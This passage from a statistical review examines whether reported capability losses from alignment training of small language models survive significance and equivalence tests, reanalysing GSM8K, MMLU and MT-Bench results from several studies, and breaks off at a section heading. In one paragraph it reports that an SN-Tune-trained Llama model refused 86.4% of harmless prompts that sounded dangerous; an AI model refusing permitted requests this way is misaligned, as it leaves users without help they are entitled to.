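In a pilot run, extraction seemed to get much worse partway through training. Accuracy fell to 55.0% under strict string matching, which accepts only answers identical to the reference. Of the 72 answers marked wrong, 69 had the right content in a different form, such as "1" instead of "Item 1". Once the scoring program accepted both forms, accuracy was 98.1%. In the main experiment, average accuracy over eight seeds at the same stage was 61.6% with strict matching and 98.8% with the corrected rule.

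Yuan credits both the corrected scoring and the equivalence test with preventing a false conclusion, but only the scoring could have done so, because an equivalence test on the strict scores would have confirmed a collapse. The problem also persisted to the end of training, when 9% of extraction answers still used the other form, enough on its own to exceed the five-point margin.

### How far the Qwen3.5-4B result reaches

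The study is unusually careful for research on the alignment tax, but it has one author and tests one model. Training adjusted 0.034% of the parameters, GPT-4o-mini wrote the preference data, and all three tasks involve company filings. At least 81 of the 160 extraction items shared a company and section with the preference data, so familiarity may have protected performance on that task. None of the training concerned safety or refusals.

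The registration also has weaknesses. Yuan dated the final plan 18 June 2026 but did not publish the repository until 18 October, so outsiders cannot confirm the date. Two of the eight seeds also repeat the pilot, whose results Yuan had seen before fixing the plan. Leaving out those two seeds changes none of the three results.

With a five-point margin, a model could lose three points and still count as equivalent, though many papers on small models report losses of only one to three points. The extraction data support a tighter claim. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* recommends reporting an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval. For extraction, the bound is 2.1 points if the error bar covers only seeds, or about 2.4 if it covers both seeds and items (own calculation). The study therefore gives reasonable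 evidence against a three-point loss on extraction, but can't exclude a loss of one or two.

With only 160 items, even that precision depended on few answers changing, and about 2.9% of extraction answers flipped. At a flip rate of 10%, the smallest margin a single model tested on 160 items could support is 7.3 points (own calculation).

### Testing published claims of negligible cost

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy Alignment of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, trained models for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers using documents found by a search. Their method rewards the model for following the documents even when they contradict what it learned in pretraining. To check for an alignment tax, they ran six standard benchmarks and reported that Vicuna-7B's scores dropped by less than 1%.

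This correctly describes the six measured scores, but the paper gives no error bars or question counts for them. The next table shows whether the data rule out a true one-point loss, assuming the usual test sets and a flip rate of 10%. It omits TruthfulQA because the published scores don't correspond to a whole number of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Questions | Before | After | Drop | 90% interval | One-point loss ruled out? |
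|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 45.73% | 45.73% | 0.00 | −1.5 to 1.5 | no |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 73.76% | 72.94% | 0.82 | 0.3 to 1.3 | no |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 48.75% | 48.62% | 0.13 | −0.3 to 0.6 | yes |
| Winogrande | 1,267 | 69.46% | 69.61% | −0.15 | −1.6 to 1.3 | no |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 19.18% | 18.42% | 0.76 | −0.7 to 2.2 | no |

(Own calculation for the intervals, in points. Negative values are gains.)

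Only the MMLU result supports the claim, and it would still support it at a flip rate of 25%. The ARC-Challenge score did not change, but the data are also consistent with a loss of 1.5 points. On HellaSwag, the drop would be statistically significant at the assumed flip rate (p = 0.009), so "less than 1%" may describe a small but real loss.

There is more support for a claim about the average drop across these five benchmarks, which is 0.31 points with an upper limit of 0.84. But at a flip rate of 20%, the upper limit rises to 1.06 points, and the average no longer passes either (own calculation).

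The small capability loss may also be specific to Vicuna. The same method lowered Llama-2-7b's MMLU score by 2.51 points and Llama-2-7b-chat's GSM8K score by 4.55, although the chat model's MMLU score rose by 2.99. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the losses in mathematics and call for more work on them.

Kim and colleagues measured an average drop of 0.13 points across five benchmarks for Qwen2.5-7B, but the true loss could also be larger. At a flip rate of 10%, noise from HumanEval alone puts the upper limit on the average loss at 0.9 points, before counting noise from the other four benchmarks (own calculation).

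Claims about compressed models have similar gaps. Singh examined 16 claims, made in papers, model cards and company documents, that compression had left a model practically as good as before. None of the sources set a margin in advance, and none released question-by-question results for the tasks behind its claim. Ten of the claims used only words such as "negligible", and the other six quoted a score that had already been measured.

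Eleven of the 16 gave enough detail to judge their sample size, and ten of these had enough questions for a two-point margin under Singh's formula, assuming typical flip rates. So most of these claims may well be true, and Singh calls none of them false, but they lacked a test that could have shown them to be wrong.

When Singh ran such tests on published question-by-question results, most were inconclusive. Of 309 comparisons involving compressed versions of Llama 3.1, 17% showed equivalence within two points and 6% showed a significant difference. The other 78% showed neither, partly because many test sets were small.

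### Who should set the margin?

The result of an equivalence test can depend entirely on the margin. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language models by their prediction error. Five pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02, and all ten were with a margin of 0.03. In *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026), compressed models of two sizes failed a non-inferiority test with a three-point margin (p = 0.051). A slightly wider margin would probably have reversed both results, and the paper discloses that the margin was chosen after seeing the data.

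A margin therefore has to come from something other than the result. In medicine, it can come from patients. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain on a 100-millimetre scale, where 9 millimetres is the point at which patients say they feel "slightly better" instead of "equal". A developer could similarly find out how large a loss on GSM8K has to be before users of a mathematics tutor notice more wrong answers.

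Without such evidence, the margin should at least be clearly smaller than the effects under debate. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) justified its 5-point margin by comparison with the 30-to-48-point gap it was studying, and also reported results for margins of 3 and 7 points. In *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), the 5-point margin was as large as the effect in question, so a finding of equivalence could not rule that effect out, as the paper notes. For an alignment tax of one to three points, the margin should therefore be one point or less.

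The margin should also depend on how serious errors are. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses a margin of 2 points but advises a smaller one where a wrong action is much worse than having someone review it. A one-point loss might be acceptable in a chatbot that suggests recipes but not in a model that checks drug doses.

As a fallback for fields without agreed standards, Lakens proposes setting the margin at the smallest effect the study has the resources to detect. For the alignment tax, this would favor small benchmarks because their margins would be wider. With HumanEval's 164 problems and a flip rate of 10%, the margin would be 7.2 points (own calculation), so a model could lose 5 points and still pass. Lakens accepts that such wide margins mainly show how little can be concluded from the data.

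Developers also have a reason to prefer wide margins, since they want to report that their training did no harm. The people who rely on the model are better placed to decide how much loss they can accept. If a developer has to choose the margin, publishing it before training and the full interval afterwards lets others apply a stricter margin. *Alignment Pretraining* called average losses of 2 to 4 points minimal, but those losses would be too large for a reader with a one-point margin.

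Any margin must also be smaller than the gap between the original model's score and chance. Otherwise, a model that starts close to chance could lose all the ability the benchmark measures and still pass. Losses within the margin can also add up over repeated training. If a developer aligns a model three times and each version is non-inferior to the previous one within one point, the final model could be almost three points worse than the original. The developer therefore needs to compare each new version with the original model as well as with the previous version.

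## Which reported losses in small models survive a significance test?

Papers on alignment training rarely publish which questions a model got right, so readers can't count how many answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They can still test most reported losses using the two scores and the number of questions. They can calculate how many answers would have had to flip for the drop to stop being significant, then judge whether that many flips is plausible.

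### A test that needs only two scores

A drop is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors. Since the paired standard error is close to √(f/n) for small drops, the highest flip rate at which a drop δ is still significant is

break-even flip rate ≈ nδ²/3.84,

where 3.84 is the square of 1.96 and δ is a fraction. On GSM8K, with 1,319 questions, the break-even flip rate is 3% for a one-point drop, 14% for two points and 31% for three. On MMLU, with 14,042 questions, it is 37% for one point. For two points the formula gives 146%, which means that the drop is significant at any flip rate.

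The unpaired formula is a cautious check because it nearly always overstates the error bar, so a drop with an unpaired z-score of at least 1.96 survives the significance test.

A loss **fails** here if its break-even flip rate is below 5%. That limit is a judgement based on the compression experiments, where even the lightest compression of the 8B model flipped 4.5% of answers. Alignment training probably flips more. A loss that fails may still be real, but the scores are poor evidence for it.

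Between these limits, whether a loss is significant depends on the flip rate. Wang's rule, a default for such cases, halves the variance of the unpaired formula, which multiplies the unpaired z-score by 1.41. A loss with an unpaired z-score of 1.39 or more is then significant.

If a paper reports eight results, a Bonferroni correction raises the critical value in the same formula from 3.84 to 7.5. If the questions come in clusters, the break-even flip rate must also be divided by the design effect.

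### A worked case: two models and five settings

In the GSM8K results of *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, the meaning of a drop depends on a setting called λ. The team first fine-tuned each base model on conversations. They then added one layer near the model's input and trained only that layer with DPO, on preferences about helpful, honest and harmless answers. To choose each next word, the system computes one set of scores with the added layer and one without it, and mixes them:

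mixed scores = λ × (scores with the layer) + (1 − λ) × (scores without it).

Setting λ = 0 gives the model before DPO, and λ = 1 gives the DPO-trained model. At λ = 2, the system doubles the trained model's scores and subtracts the original model's, which pushes the model further in the direction of DPO than training did.

| λ | Llama-3.1-8B | Change | Qwen2.5-7B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.01% | | 82.22% | |
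| 0.5 | 60.05% | +3.04 | 77.75% | −4.47 |
| 1 | 60.65% | +3.64 | 72.71% | −9.51 |
| 1.5 | 57.92% | +0.91 | 68.99% | −13.23 |
| 2 | 54.74% | −2.27 | 65.50% | −16.72 |

(Own calculation for the changes, in points.)

Llama's accuracy fell from 57.01% to 54.74%, a net loss of 30 out of 1,319 questions. An unpaired test gives a z-score of 1.18 and a p-value of 0.24, which Wang's rule lowers only to 0.10. In a paired test, the loss is significant only if fewer than about 18% of the answers flipped between correct and incorrect, a break-even rate calculated as 30²/(3.84 × 1,319). A flip rate that low is possible for a small added layer, but the actual rate is unknown.

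The DPO-trained Llama model gained 48 correct answers at λ = 1, with an unpaired z-score of 1.90 and a break-even flip rate of 45%, so there is better evidence for a gain from DPO than for a loss. Extrapolating from λ = 1 to λ = 2 reduced the number of correct answers by 78 (z = 3.1), a loss that remains significant after correction for the ten possible pairs of settings.

Qwen's losses are far too large to be noise from the choice of questions. The unpaired z-score is 5.9 at λ = 1 and 10.0 at λ = 2. Ordinary DPO lowers Qwen's score by 9.5 points, which is too much to fit the paper's description that reasoning ability "decreases slightly" with alignment.

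Two of the Qwen scores, 82.22% and 77.75%, don't correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 1,319. Both lie exactly halfway between two possible scores, so each may be an average of the scores from the evaluation program's strict and flexible ways of reading an answer. If so, part of the loss could come from a change in answer format, which readers could check only if the strict and flexible scores were published separately.

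### Sixteen results on GSM8K

The same test can be applied to three more studies of models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters.

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, trained three models to refuse harmful requests, once by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on refusals and once by direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of a safe and a harmful answer. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned a reasoning model, s1.1-7B, on three safety datasets. *Alignment Pretraining* compares a 6.9-billion-parameter baseline with three models that were also trained on documents about well-behaved AI systems. All four then received the same SFT and DPO.

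GSM8K is the only benchmark that all four studies used, so the table includes every GSM8K result from training that did not use a remedy for the alignment tax. For the λ experiment, it shows only the trained model and the strongest setting. It also includes gains, because selecting only losses would exaggerate the tax. The four studies don't come from a systematic search, so the share of losses that survive a significance test is weak evidence about the whole literature. Each score is a single figure, with no spread across training seeds.

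| Study | Model and training | Before | After | Drop | Unpaired z | Break-even flip rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* | Llama-3.1-8B, DPO (λ = 1) | 57.01 | 60.65 | −3.64 | −1.90 | 45% | gain, depends |
| | Llama-3.1-8B, λ = 2 | 57.01 | 54.74 | 2.27 | 1.18 | 18% | depends |
| | Qwen2.5-7B, DPO (λ = 1) | 82.22 | 72.71 | 9.51 | 5.9 | over 100% | survives |
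| | Qwen2.5-7B, λ = 2 | 82.22 | 65.50 | 16.72 | 10.0 | over 100% | survives |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, SFT | 50.34 | 45.79 | 4.55 | 2.34 | 71% | survives |
| | Llama-3-8B, DPO | 50.34 | 49.51 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 2% | fails |
| | Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 83.09 | 80.52 | 2.57 | 1.72 | 23% | depends |
| | Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | 83.09 | 86.81 | −3.72 | −2.67 | 47% | gain survives |
| | Mistral-7B-Instruct, SFT | 33.43 | 30.63 | 2.80 | 1.54 | 27% | depends |
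| | Mistral-7B-Instruct, DPO | 33.43 | 34.80 | −1.37 | −0.74 | 6% | gain, depends |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B, DirectRefusal | 81.0 | 26.6 | 54.4 | 33 | over 100% | survives |
| | s1.1-7B, STAR-1 | 81.0 | 66.3 | 14.7 | 8.7 | over 100% | survives |
| | s1.1-7B, R1-ACT | 81.0 | 35.2 | 45.8 | 27 | over 100% | survives |
| *Alignment Pretraining* | documents throughout | 35 | 30 | 5 | 2.7 | 86% | survives |
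| | documents in the last tenth | 35 | 37 | −2 | −1.1 | 14% | gain, depends |
| | documents at the very end | 35 | 36 | −1 | −0.5 | 3% | gain fails |

(Own calculation for the last four columns. Scores in per cent, drops in points. "Before" is the baseline model in the last three rows, whose scores are rounded to whole points.)

Seven of the eleven losses survive, the smallest of which is 4.55 points. The four losses below three points, including one of 0.83 points, do not. Under Wang's rule, the SFT losses of 2.57 and 2.80 points would be significant, with p-values of about 0.02 and 0.03, but Llama's loss of 2.27 points would not.

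### Refusal training compared with DPO

MMLU has more than ten times as many questions, so it can confirm much smaller losses. Three of the four studies used it.

| Study | Model and training | Before | After | Drop | Unpaired z | Break-even flip rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* | Llama-3.1-8B, DPO (λ = 1) | 59.78 | 59.91 | −0.13 | −0.2 | below 1% | gain fails |
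| | Llama-3.1-8B, λ = 2 | 59.78 | 60.01 | −0.23 | −0.4 | 2% | gain fails |
| | Qwen2.5-7B, DPO (λ = 1) | 71.39 | 70.37 | 1.02 | 1.9 | 38% | depends |
| | Qwen2.5-7B, λ = 2 | 71.39 | 69.31 | 2.08 | 3.8 | over 100% | survives |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, SFT | 65.36 | 63.75 | 1.61 | 2.8 | 95% | survives |
| | Llama-3-8B, DPO | 65.36 | 65.46 | −0.10 | −0.2 | below 1% | gain fails |
| | Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 74.21 | 71.91 | 2.30 | 4.3 | over 100% | survives |
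| | Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | 74.21 | 73.97 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 2% | fails |
| | Mistral-7B-Instruct, SFT | 53.74 | 53.28 | 0.46 | 0.8 | 8% | depends |
| | Mistral-7B-Instruct, DPO | 53.74 | 53.60 | 0.14 | 0.2 | below 1% | fails |
| *Alignment Pretraining* | documents throughout | 53 | 51 | 2 | 3.4 | over 100% | survives if above 1.2 points |
| | documents in the last tenth | 53 | 47 | 6 | 10 | over 100% | survives |
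| | documents at the very end | 53 | 47 | 6 | 10 | over 100% | survives |

(Own calculation for the last four columns, with the full test set. Because of rounding, the two-point drop could be anything from one to three points.)

A loss of 1.61 points survives on MMLU, while losses of 2.57 and 2.80 points remain uncertain on GSM8K.

In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, all three losses that survive the significance test on these two benchmarks come from SFT on refusals. DPO produced no surviving loss and one surviving gain, on GSM8K. The SFT runs went through their refusal data 16 times, while the DPO runs went through a different dataset three times. Because the algorithm, the data and the amount of training all differed, these results don't show that DPO harms capabilities less in general.

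The evidence that the SFT recipe causes harm is stronger when the three models are combined. They lost 4.5, 2.6 and 2.8 points on GSM8K, an average of 3.3. A test that treats each model as one observation gives a 95% interval of 0.6 to 6.0 points (p = 0.03). With only three models, the test relies heavily on the losses being roughly normally distributed, but its error bar includes differences between training runs, which no test on a single model can measure. On MMLU, the average loss is 1.5 points, and the interval runs from a gain of 0.9 to a loss of 3.8 (own calculation).

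The team lost precision on the third benchmark, HellaSwag, by limiting each task to 2,000 examples, which left out four fifths of its questions. The break-even flip rate for a one-point drop is 5% with 2,000 questions, but would be 26% with all 10,042. The limit didn't affect GSM8K, which has fewer than 2,000 questions. It apparently didn't affect MMLU either, because the evaluation program applies such limits to each of MMLU's 57 subjects separately.

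### Does the remedy work?

Yu and colleagues set out to explain the alignment tax as well as measure it. They suggest that ordinary alignment training causes the tax by also changing weights that matter for other skills. They searched each model for a "refusal circuit", a small set of internal units that can produce refusals without the rest. Their remedy, Safety Circuit Alignment (SCA), changes only the weights of these units.

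With SFT, the Llama model lost 4.55 points on GSM8K under ordinary training and 1.44 under SCA. The first loss is statistically significant and the second isn't, but showing that SCA is better requires comparing the two trained models directly. The SCA-trained model answered 41 more questions correctly, with an unpaired z-score of 1.6 and a break-even flip rate of 33%. Under Wang's rule, that difference would be significant (own calculation).

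The control experiment is a more serious problem for the explanation. When the team trained an equal number of randomly chosen units, this Llama model lost only 1.29 points, two questions fewer than with SCA. SCA may therefore limit the loss on this benchmark simply by changing fewer weights. It did protect against harmful requests better than random selection in this comparison, but that is a separate claim from preserving mathematical ability.

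The study reports results from repeated training runs only for safety. Across four seeds, the share of harmful requests that succeeded had a standard deviation of 2.4 to 7.0 points, depending on the model and method. There are no such figures for GSM8K or MMLU, so differences between training runs could explain part of the apparent reduction in capability loss.

Another baseline, SN-Tune, trains only "safety neurons" that an earlier method identified. It lost 18.8 points on GSM8K with Llama, 12.7 with Qwen and 4.6 with Mistral, and all three losses survive the unpaired test. Training only a small part of a model can therefore still cause large losses. The Llama version refused 86.4% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, so some of its wrong answers on GSM8K may have been refusals. Refusals can't explain the 7.6 points it lost on MMLU, however, if the evaluation used the standard method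 of comparing the probabilities of the answer options.

### Very large losses in a reasoning model

The losses in s1.1-7B are so large that sampling noise is almost irrelevant. Xie and colleagues trained the whole model for five passes through each of three safety datasets. Average accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 57.8% to 18.5% after training on DirectRefusal, which contains short, fixed reasoning followed by a refusal. It fell to 40.7% with STAR-1, which contains longer reasoning about safety policies, and to 21.1% with R1-ACT, which teaches the model to assess the harm in a request step by step.

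These averages come from twelve drops, eleven of which are significant in the unpaired test. The exception is an 8.6-point drop on GPQA Diamond, from 39.9% to 31.3%, after training on STAR-1. The benchmark has only 198 questions. The unpaired z-score is 1.8, but the loss is probably real because the break-even flip rate is 38%, above the roughly 23% expected under Wang's rule (own calculation).

On the same benchmark, the models trained on DirectRefusal and R1-ACT fell to 25.8% and 24.7%. Random guessing among four options gives 25%, so these models had lost almost all the ability the test could measure.

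The MMLU-Pro scores also look suspicious because s1.1-7B scored only 4.3% after training on R1-ACT. Most of the questions have ten options, so guessing should score a little over 10%. Forgetting alone can't explain a score that low. The model must often have given no usable answer, perhaps because it refused, reached the 5,000-token limit while still reasoning, or used a format that the scoring model could not parse.

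The evaluation seems to have had problems with other models too. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 60.4% on GSM8K in this study, while its base version scored 83.1% in Yu and colleagues' experiments, with five worked examples in the prompt. The tests leave little doubt that safety training changed s1.1-7B's measured scores, but they don't show how much of the change came from lost reasoning ability and how much from failure to produce a readable answer.

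Xie and colleagues suggest that the damage comes from training on text that another model wrote. Their remedy has s1.1-7B rewrite the safety examples in its own words before training. This reduced the average loss from 39.3 to 9.1 points on DirectRefusal, from 17.1 to 13.7 on STAR-1, and from 36.7 to 15.5 on R1-ACT. The STAR-1 reduction of 3.4 points is significant, with a standard error of 1.5 under the unpaired formula (own calculation). However, that average combines gains on three tests with a fall on the fourth, MMLU-Pro, from 11.0% to 7.6%, which has an unpaired z-score of about 9.

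### Alignment pretraining without repeated runs

*Alignment Pretraining* reports average losses of 2 to 4 points across seven benchmarks, with scores rounded to whole points. Averaging those scores gives losses of about 4.6 points when the documents appeared throughout pretraining, 2.1 when they appeared only in the last tenth, and 1.9 when only at the very end.

Even with the unpaired formula, the standard error of each average is at most about 0.7 points, so all three losses are statistically significant (own calculation, assuming the usual test sets and at least 1,000 questions for CUTE, a test of spelling and similar skills). Two of the three models fell from 53% to 47% on MMLU, although the paper describes these scores as largely consistent. With 14,042 questions, this six-point loss is among the clearest results in the study.

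These tests show that particular models differ, but not that the alignment documents caused the difference, because the team trained only one model of each type. The model with documents throughout pretraining was trained separately from the baseline, on data in a different order. The other two models started from the same pretrained checkpoint as the baseline, which removes the noise from separate pretraining but not the noise from later training.

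The loss of 2.1 points would no longer be significant if the average scores of otherwise identical runs had a standard deviation above 0.6 points. For the loss of 4.6 points, the limit is 1.6 points (own calculations). The paper does not estimate this standard deviation because each pretraining run took about 20,000 hours on H100 GPUs.

Another model, pretrained without alignment documents on data filtered to remove most discussion of AI, averaged 1.4 points below the baseline (own calculation from the rounded scores). This difference combines the effect of the filtering with ordinary variation between runs, so it doesn't measure noise alone. It does suggest caution about attributing all of a two-point loss to the alignment documents.

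### An early study that can't be tested

The 2023 study by Lin and colleagues is one of the best-known reports of an alignment tax in a small model. In the main experiments, the team had OpenLLaMA-3B write 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, then trained it on the answer to each prompt that a reward model scored highest. They repeated this for ten rounds. As the rewards rose, reading comprehension and translation steadily declined, while common-sense accuracy rose at first and then fell.

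The paper plots these losses as curves of benchmark score against reward but doesn't give the exact before-and-after scores that the test needs, so the losses **cannot be tested**. The consistent downward trend is some evidence of a real loss, because a single unlucky score wouldn't produce it. But neighbouring points on a curve come from the same training run and the same questions, so ten rounds can't be counted as independent experiments.

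Exact scores alone would not be enough to test the losses in reading comprehension and translation. F1, the reading comprehension metric, gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the reference. The unpaired formula still works as a cautious bound, because a score between 0 and 1 can't vary more than a right-or-wrong score with the same average. But the questions share passages, so the test would also need a design effect. BLEU, the translation metric, compares word sequences across the whole test set instead of averaging sentence scores, so it needs a bootstrap on the individual translations.

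For one of the reinforcement-learning methods, Lin and colleagues trained with three seeds and kept the best model. This is a sensible way to get a good model, but it discards the information needed to judge how much the capability loss varies between seeds. Their only table of exact scores compares aligned 7-billion-parameter models with versions whose weights they had averaged with those of the model before alignment, so it measures how much capability the averaging recovered, not how much was lost in alignment training.

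### Models under 4 billion parameters

Evidence on still smaller models is thinner, and much of it comes from tests that are hard to compare with GSM8K or MMLU. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* trained two models of this size with DPO but reported only conversation benchmarks for them. One of these, MT-Bench, has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and another language model rates the answers from 1 to 10. The paper calls the falling scores on the follow-up questions an alignment tax, because its DPO data contained only single questions.

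| Model | Before DPO | DPO (λ = 1) | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.30 | 6.59 | 6.68 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.53 | 6.36 | 6.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.43 | 7.13 | 7.04 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.01 | 6.70 | 5.58 |

(MT-Bench ratings for the follow-up question.)

Both models under 4 billion parameters improved after DPO, and so did Llama-3.1-8B. Only Qwen2.5-7B got worse.

For ratings, the break-even value is a standard deviation instead of a flip rate. With 80 questions, Qwen2.5-7B's loss of 0.31 at λ = 1 is significant only if the rating changes have a standard deviation below 1.4, which is unlikely on a ten-point scale. The loss of 1.43 at λ = 2 is significant if the standard deviation is below 6.5. Even if the two sets of ratings were unrelated, the standard deviation could be at most 6.4, and only if every rating were 1 or 10, so this loss survives the test (own calculation).

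This significant result applies only to the extrapolated model and the judge the team used. Ordinary DPO on all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B raised the follow-up score from 7.01 to 7.80. When the researchers repeated the added-layer experiment after a second round of training on conversations, the loss at λ = 2 shrank to 0.14.

Two studies from earlier sections report accuracy for models of this size. Hu and colleagues found that instruction tuning lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 28.7% to 28.1%. If they used all 12,032 questions, this loss is significant only if fewer than about 11% of answers flipped between right and wrong. Wang's rule suggests that 20% did, so the loss is probably not significant. Gemma-3-1B gained three points, which is well above the threshold for significance (own calculation).

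In the DPO study that tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, the gain under strict matching and the loss under flexible extraction are both statistically significant at any flip rate, although they can't both reflect the model's mathematical ability. A significance test can't resolve this conflict because it doesn't check whether the answers were scored correctly.

### Correcting for the number of tests and for clusters

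The significance tests so far don't correct for the number of comparisons in each study. Yu and colleagues report 18 results for ordinary training, one for each combination of three models, two training methods and three benchmarks. After applying Holm's procedure to the unpaired p-values, only Qwen's loss of 2.30 points on MMLU remains significant. The losses of 4.55 points on GSM8K and 1.61 points on MMLU are no longer significant.

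The unpaired formula and the correction are both conservative, and together they may be too strict. With Wang's rule instead, four of the 18 results remain significant after Holm's procedure: the two MMLU losses, Llama's loss on GSM8K and Qwen's gain on GSM8K. The SFT losses of 2.57 and 2.80 points are no longer significant (own calculation).

The λ experiment makes 32 comparisons, testing four settings against the original for two models on four benchmarks. A Bonferroni correction for all 32 replaces 3.84 in the formula with 10.0. This doesn't change the results for Qwen's GSM8K losses at λ = 1 and λ = 2 or its MMLU loss at λ = 2. The break-even flip rate falls from 38% to 15% for Qwen's one-point MMLU loss at λ = 1, and from 18% to 7% for Llama's 2.27-point GSM8K loss (own calculation). The correction leaves very little evidence of a loss for Llama.

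GSM8K's questions are separate problems, so it needs no obvious correction for clusters. MMLU needs one only if the claim is about academic knowledge in general rather than the 57 subjects it tests. Two total scores aren't enough to calculate the design effect, but Kotawala's measurements on MMLU-Pro allow a rough estimate. If changes within a subject were as strongly correlated as in his median pair of models, the design effect on MMLU would be about 1.25. It would be 2.6 with the third-highest correlation among his pairs and 9.7 with the highest.

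For Llama's SFT loss of 1.61 points, these design effects would lower the break-even flip rate from 95% to 76%, 36% and 10% respectively (own calculation). The loss is therefore convincing unless refusal training damaged a few subjects much more than the rest. The scores for each subject, which the evaluation program produces automatically, would show whether that happened.

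## Does the evidence show that small models lose more than large ones?

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that the alignment tax shrinks as models grow. It bases this on two early Anthropic papers, which tested models of up to 52 billion parameters. The claim compares the capability loss in a small model with the loss in a large one, so it needs a test of the difference between the two losses.

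### Testing the gap between two drops

A significant loss in one model and a non-significant loss in another do not show that the first model lost more. In this invented example, both drops have the same standard error:

| | Drop | SE | p (two-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-billion-parameter model | 2.5 points | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| 50-billion-parameter model | 1.5 points | 1.0 | 0.13 |
| Gap between the drops | 1.0 point | 1.4 | 0.48 |

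(Own calculation.)

The gap is the small model's drop minus the large model's drop. If the errors in the two drops are independent, their variances add up:

SE (gap) = √(SE_small² + SE_large²).

If all four models (small and large, before and after training) answer the same questions, a researcher can subtract the large model's change from the small model's change on each question and compute the standard error from those differences. If training tends to flip the same questions in the same direction in both models, this standard error is smaller than the one the formula gives.

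When both models have the same flip rate f, the variance of the gap is twice that of a single drop. Detecting a gap therefore takes about twice as many questions as detecting a drop of the same size:

n ≈ 15.7 × f/gap².

At a flip rate of 10%, detecting a two-point gap between the small model's loss and the large model's takes 3,920 questions, compared with 1,960 to detect a two-point drop in one model. The smallest gap detectable with 80% power is 1.1 points on MMLU and 3.4 points on GSM8K (own calculation).

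Adding test questions doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. If the true drop varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.75 points, and the researcher trains one model of each size, the two models' drops must differ by at least 2.1 points to be significant, even with unlimited questions (own calculation).

### What a trend over several sizes adds

A researcher who aligns more than two sizes can fit a straight line to the drops. If xᵢ is the logarithm of model i's size and δᵢ is its drop, the slope and its standard error are

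b = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)δᵢ / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² and SE(b) = SE(δ) / √Σ(xᵢ − x̄)².

The estimated gap between the smallest and largest models is the slope multiplied by the difference between their x values. The table shows how the precision of this estimate improves when the model sizes are evenly spaced on the logarithmic scale.

| Number of sizes | SE of the gap, as a multiple of one drop's SE | Multiplier for a 95% interval based on scatter |
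|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | not possible |
| 3 | 1.41 | 12.7 |
| 5 | 1.26 | 3.2 |
| 7 | 1.13 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 2.3 |

(Own calculation, assuming equally precise drops and a straight-line trend.)

Adding a third model size midway between the other two doesn't change the estimated slope, but it helps to check whether the trend is straight. Testing seven sizes improves the slope's precision as much as asking 56% more questions would with two sizes.

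The last column matters more when each size has only one training run. A line can always be drawn through two points, so two sizes can't show how much results vary between training runs. With more sizes, the scatter around the line includes that variation, and a confidence interval based on the scatter accounts for it.

If only the gap in capability loss between the smallest and largest models matters, repeating the training at those two sizes estimates it more precisely than spreading the same number of models across sizes. With four models at each extreme, the standard error of the gap is 0.71 times that of a single model's drop, compared with 1.08 times for eight models at evenly spaced sizes (own calculation).

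### Points lost or share lost

The answer can also depend on how loss is measured. Suppose a small model falls from 28% to 25% on a four-option test, while a large one falls from 70% to 65%. The large model lost more points, but the small model lost 100% of its score above the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 11% for the large model.

Shares are much less precise for a model that scores near chance. If each drop has a standard error of 1 point, the 95% interval for the small model's share runs from 35% to more than 100%, and the large model's runs from 7% to 15% (own calculation, treating the starting scores as exact). A comparison of model sizes therefore works best on a benchmark where even the smallest model scores well above chance.

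### The 2021 study mostly tested a prompt

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Anthropic researchers tested seven sizes of one model family, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They mainly used a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful assistant. On two Python coding tests, HumanEval and QuixBugs, the prompt lowered the smaller models' scores and raised those of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters.

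This result concerns prompting, so it isn't an alignment tax as defined here. The researchers suggest that the prompt confused the smaller models. It left their weights unchanged, so deleting it would have restored their scores.

The coding tests were also small. The paper plots the scores as curves, and the captions mention no error bars. At a flip rate of 10%, HumanEval can reliably detect a gap between two model sizes only if it is at least 9.8 points (own calculation). The team also sampled answers with some randomness, which adds noise.

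The researchers did train the models in a second experiment, using a method called context distillation. They recorded the word probabilities that the 52-billion-parameter model produced with the prompt, then trained models of every size to reproduce them without it. They measured the loss of capability on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Both the prompt and the distillation caused a small loss that, according to the paper, did not depend significantly on model size.

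The only training result in this part of the study therefore doesn't support the claim that small models lose more, but it isn't strong evidence against the claim either. The small models learned from a much larger teacher, which may have offset some of the damage. Formatting changes to the Lambada passages also moved the scores far more than the prompt did.

### The 2022 study found a real contrast

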